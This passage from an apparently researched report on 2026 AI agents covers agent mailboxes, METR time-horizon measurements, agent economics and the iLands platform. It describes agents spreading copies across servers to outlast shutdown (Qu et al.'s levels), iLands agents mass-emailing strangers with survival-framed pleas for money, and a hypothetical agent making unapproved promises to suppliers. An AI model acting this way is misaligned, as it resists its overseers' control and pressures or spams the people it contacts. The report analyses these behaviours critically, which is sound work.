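Muse quickly climbed to the top of app store charts after its launch, Constantin writes, citing Bloomberg. Meta offered it to adults in the US on phones, on the web and through WhatsApp. Most use was free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. The chart position shows that many people downloaded Muse, but not how many connected an email account, let it buy anything or were still using it a month later. A free app from Meta would probably attract a lot of downloads in any case.

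Cue's launch was much smaller. Users needed an invitation code, and the iPhone version was still waiting for Apple's approval. Manus reported that the launch film had passed 1.7 million views on X. TMTPost cites press reports that Manus's parent company had raised more than $500 million at a target valuation of about $4 billion, though the investors may well have been backing the company's older agent rather than Cue.

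### Agents with a company mailbox

Companies had been able to buy the parts of such an agent for some months. In April 2026 Nylas, which sells email and calendar software to developers, released a test version of Agent Accounts (Nylas, 2026). Each account is a mailbox that can send and receive mail, host meetings and answer invitations. Developers control it with the commands they already use for a person's connected mailbox, so they can move an agent out of an employee's inbox without rewriting much of their software.

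Inkbox, a startup backed by Y Combinator, sells email addresses, phone numbers, access to Apple's iMessage and permanent internet addresses for receiving data from other services, all for use by AI agents. Its founders had been building agents that used websites, and every login seemed to require a confirmation email or a security code. They had to combine separate services for mail, calls and internet connections, none of which had a record of activity in the others. Inkbox also stores an agent's passwords in encrypted form and handles two-factor login codes. Keeping passwords and codes in one place is convenient, but an attacker who controlled the agent might be able to use both.

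For an agent with a mailbox to be part of an organisation, the company also needs a record of who is responsible for it, such as an entry in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. If the agent promises a supplier early payment from a company address, the company can find the promise in the mailbox and use the record to see which manager should deal with the supplier. Neither would have stopped the agent from making the promise, so the company would still need a rule about which messages a person must approve.

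Manus began selling a team plan on 13 October, at $20 a month per paid seat. Employees share projects, files and "skills", which are reusable methods for particular jobs. Administrators can see activity logs, control who has access and require everyone to use the same skill. The more expensive Enterprise plan adds limits on each person's use, controls on the agents' network access and the ability to preserve records for a legal case. These controls mostly manage people who use agents, whereas Nylas and Inkbox give agents their own accounts.

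The company cites its own use of Manus as evidence that the agent works. Product managers use it to sort feedback from Slack, and team leaders use it to assign work and track progress. When a customer reports a fault, a bot checks the company's code and suggests causes and fixes before an employee takes over. Manus says this keeps the team small and fast, but gives no figures for time saved, wrong diagnoses or employees' corrections. Andon Labs has published more revealing details about Luna's mistakes as a shop manager.

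Manus's staff joke that in Slack they sometimes can't tell whether they are talking to a colleague or to Manus. The company presents this as a sign of quality. It is also a reason to label the agent's messages in an office where it can assign work, because an employee who doubts an instruction needs to know whether a manager gave it.

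## How much work agents finish alone, and whether they can pay their own way, 2026

Companies that sell agents rarely publish how often those agents finish a job correctly. Outside researchers have tried to measure this, mostly with software tasks, and by late 2026 the best agents could often complete work that takes a person about a week. Agents have had much more trouble earning enough to cover their running costs, even when they spend less than $2 a week.

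### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

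The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human professionals, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with full instructions and automatic scoring. The professionals are new to each project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a newly hired freelancer could do in two hours. Booking a room for Thursday would be a short task on this scale, but it depends on a librarian's reply, and METR's tasks mostly don't involve other people.

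Time horizons have grown quickly. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had guessed the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported in November that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

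The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, which should make the newest estimates less uncertain, though its full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

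Equal multiples of task length also differ in how hard they are to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that took them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but not the more recent growth from hours to days.

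METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, where the models did worse. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). This matters for an agent that has to make a living, because deciding what to sell and to whom is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

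### Freelance projects and everyday use

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design. People compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, from Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026). Newer models have long since replaced the ones in that test, so the score is a 2025 baseline and doesn't show what agents can do now. OSWorld 2.0 tests a different kind of work, long office tasks, and the best agent fully completed 41.7% of them.

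The index has a strict standard, because a client who ordered an animation won't pay for an unfinished one. But the agent starts with a finished brief and a waiting client. The index doesn't test whether it can find a client, agree on a price or deal with requests for changes, which a freelancer also has to do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, looked at how people use agents in their own work. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, half of all uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

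New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Users who let the agent run have to watch for mistakes and stop it when one appears, whereas approving every step leaves little need to interrupt.

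The study can't show how much of the work was right. During a 45-minute stretch, the agent might have been doing a difficult job well, or it might have been stuck. The data also came from one company's product, whose users mostly write software and can usually see quickly whether it works. And people choose what to hand over, so short stretches may reflect short requests more than the model's limits.

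### How small errors add up

Suppose booking the room takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the errand, the agent's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed about 90% of the time, yet the two would look almost identical in a short demonstration.

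A long time horizon doesn't make an agent dependable. If an agent completes half of all 40-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in any hour, it would complete 80% of 13-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks about 35 minutes long. METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Real agents can do better than this simple model predicts because they can correct themselves. An agent that picks the wrong Thursday on a calendar can notice and pick again. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of booking the room rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better than before.

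This probably helps explain why agents have advanced fastest in programming, where they can run tests to check whether the code works. No test shows whether an email to a librarian had the right tone, and an agent can't take back an email or a cryptocurrency payment after noticing a mistake. A second agent running on the same model may miss the same errors, as Claudius's AI chief executive did.

Retrying a whole task helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's results, no number of attempts would complete more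 than about two-thirds of the tasks. A single average score also doesn't show an agent's owner which tasks are in the reliable third and can be handed over with confidence.

As with AutoGPT, an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step. Qu and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to agents that support themselves.

### What it takes for an agent to pay for itself

An agent loses money when its work fails, because customers don't pay for failed work and the agent still has to pay for the attempt. Qu and colleagues consider what would happen if agents overcame this problem. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

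| Level | What the agent can do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2 | Hold money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it shuts it down, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Also keep going by starting copies of itself on other servers | Authorities or companies shut copies down faster than new ones start |
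| 4 | Also change its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | In theory, no single organisation could |

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even, meaning its expected revenue over some period at least equals its expected costs. Qu and colleagues list five costs: running the model (inference), outside tools, hosting, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

Suppose an agent earns $30 in a week from two $15 research jobs. It spends $20 on inference, $3 on tools, $5 on its server, $1 on fees and $4 on redoing failed work, a total of $33, which leaves it $3 short. If no work had needed redoing, it would have finished the week $1 ahead. A third $15 job would also close the gap if finding and doing it cost no more than $12.

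The result also depends on which costs the owner counts. If the owner pays for the server and leaves it out of the accounts, the same week shows a $2 profit. Claims that an agent supports itself are hard to assess without a full list of who paid for what and how much time the owner spent.

An agent can also break even on average and still run out of money. If it earns $70 one week and nothing the next, its average of $35 a week covers weekly costs of $33. But if the week without income comes first, it can't cover its costs unless someone gave it money at the start.

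Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are "a near-term possibility". They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and that the economics are a large part of the reason. But they argue that profits from a narrow line of work or an occasional good week could be enough to sustain an agent, and they expect falling costs to make more kinds of work profitable.

The paper's best example of earnings is weak. In a LinkedIn post, a developer described an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. The paper doesn't include the agent's running costs. Another model it mentions costs roughly a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week if run around the clock, which would leave an agent with the same income about $32 for everything else.

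Cheaper models reduce what an agent spends, but this helps the agent less than it seems to, because customers can also do the job themselves with a model for less money. An agent that sells short articles has to offer something better than the customer could get from a chatbot, or save them enough trouble to justify the price.

### What a wallet doesn't provide

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) survey how cryptocurrency and AI fit together in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They see promise in agents making crypto payments, which have low fees and don't require a human account holder. They also want crypto's supporters to show with numbers that it works better than ordinary payment systems, and they think the two fields are at a very early stage of combining. They warn that agents with cryptocurrency could become impossible to stop, but consider it an open question which threats are realistic.

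A wallet lets an agent pay automatically, but it doesn't make the agent independent, because the agent still relies on whoever runs its model and its server. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in a wallet that only it can use. If its model provider closes its account, it has no model to decide how to spend the money. If its host turns off the server, the program stops, and the wallet's key may be lost too.

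An agent could reduce this dependence by saving enough to switch providers, or by running an open model on rented computers. Qu and colleagues note that some model services and hosting companies already accept cryptocurrency. But the agent would have to arrange the switch before anyone turned it off, and the new provider could also turn it off. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this continued dependence in their second level, where an agent pays all its bills but can still lose its host.

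The earlier cases fit this distinction. Truth Terminal, Spore.fun's original agent and Claudius all brought in money. But the people behind Truth Terminal and Spore.fun could still shut their agents down, and Claudius couldn't buy anything without a person's approval.

In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from a sender describing itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. He reprints it in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The sender wrote that it had a server, a metered budget for its model, a wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to raise that balance to $10. It also wrote that its rules barred it from using its operator's identity, forging documents, getting around identity checks, or claiming to be human.

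If that description is accurate, the agent probably had a lot of freedom in how it tried to make money, but someone else chose the goal, deadline, rules and starting balance. Even reaching $10 would not have shown that it could support itself, unless the extra $5.25 also covered the cost of the server and the model.

### The iLands agents

The largest public attempt to have agents cover their own costs is iLands, a platform that PawLogic launched on 26 July 2026. Users create agents that look for paid work, publish things and deal with one another. According to the launch announcement (iLands, 2026), each agent remembers past events, keeps its earnings and absorbs its losses.

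Each iLands agent has a balance of what the company calls tokens, which are not the pieces of text that models process. Kaixin Tang, the founder, explained the system in a post that the journalist Smith (2026) shared. About 1,000 tokens represent $1 of computing. New agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, and every action uses some. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", which Tang described as recoverable. In early September, 173 of the more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, and agents spent an average of about 230 tokens a day.

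At that rate, an average agent costs 23 cents a day, or $1.61 a week. Its starting balance would last between 13 and 43 days, and one $20 job would cover almost three months. The agent would have to earn far less than the $33 a week in the example above, but its costs are artificially low because Tang said the company was covering much of them itself.

Many agents tried to reach the target by emailing strangers. Ernie Smith, a freelancer, received more than a dozen offers in three days to do his research for around $25 each (Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026)). One came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which corrected a myth on Smith's website about the origin of the 404 error and then offered its services. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness and welfare, received about 40 such emails in a week. Most asked for donations or paid work.

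Some of the emails described the agent's situation as desperate. An agent called Yun wrote to the news site Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its "first $20" from outside the platform. It had listed a service for 26 days without an order. It said every action drained its token budget, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, adds that Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child, and that Futurism had no reason to buy AI-written articles when it could generate them for free.

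Some agents did find customers. In late October iLands reported 77,508 active agents on its website and featured 20 of them. One earned $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, a railway tunnel in Massachusetts. iLands called this job the first fully completed case in its "First Paycheck" programme. Another agent won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online. Others made $100 from licensing two songs, $25 from a bassline and $20 from a fantasy game.

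These payments come to $275. The agents must have earned more than this in total, since the website doesn't give amounts for every featured agent and presumably leaves out others that made sales. But at September's average rate, 77,508 agents would use about $18,000 worth of tokens a day. The agent that earned $105 could well have covered its own charges for a year, but the platform as a whole almost certainly depended on money from owners and the company.

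The payments are also weak evidence of ordinary demand, because several of the featured agents succeeded because they were unusual. One wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and received a paid commission, and the exchange led to a public debate about AI agency. Another wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord, who shared its letter. Customers like these may have been paying partly to see what an AI agent would do, much as viewers of the AI Village did when they donated to its first fundraiser. That demand could disappear once emails from agents become common.

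By December, agents were trying to sell accounts of their own failure. *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) describes hundreds of emails that agents sent to Koebler at the news site 404 Media. One agent asked for $600 for an article about working as a reporter for 78 days and earning nothing. Another said all its tokens had come from its owner. The emails give too bleak a picture, because agents with paying customers have less reason to pitch such stories. The agents' accounts may also be false, although they are consistent with the small payments shown on the company's own website.

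### Who designed the plea?

Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This may well be true in the sense that nobody told Yun to write to Futurism. In an earlier article with Emanuel Maiberg, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, Koebler (2026) confirmed that the company had added an unsubscribe link. Tang said the company was also reviewing limits on how many emails agents could send and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

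But PawLogic had created the conditions that made such emails likely. It gave each agent a balance that fell with every action, a named state for when the money ran out, and a way to earn more from strangers. Tang argued that "we didn't invent token scarcity", since computing costs money whoever pays for it. He is right about the cost, but PawLogic chose how to present it and could have sent each owner a monthly bill instead.

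The owners also had a part in it, because they created the agents and could pay for more tokens. The model wrote the words. Its training data presumably contains many appeals from people short of money, so a model told that its balance is low and that it must find work can write one without wanting to survive. Yun's phrase "survival mechanic" fairly describes the platform's rules, but it is weak evidence about what Yun wanted.

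PawLogic could test how much its design matters by giving two groups of agents the same model, tools and personas, then showing one group its falling balance and billing the other group's owners directly. If only the first group sent pleas, the balance would be the likely cause. If both did, the personas or the model's training would be more likely. PawLogic could also check the logs to see whether any owners had asked for the emails.

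The design affects more people than the owners. Qu and colleagues warned in April that an agent under pressure to earn might turn to spam or worse if that paid better than honest work. The iLands emails mostly didn't make money, but the agents kept sending them because sending an email takes very little money or effort, and the burden of reading it falls on the recipient. Limits on sending, which the company considered only after the complaints, would probably have helped recipients more than better models, since a more capable agent might write a more persuasive plea.

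Being shut down was also less final than the emails implied. When Koebler asked the company about its agents in December, Tang looked up their contacts with Koebler and brought back online some that had run out of money. A spokesperson then talked to agents that had emailed Koebler, to let them "describe their own experiences". These agents belonged to users, and Koebler described the step as highly unusual. PawLogic could therefore restart an agent with an empty balance whenever it chose, even if the agent had earned nothing.
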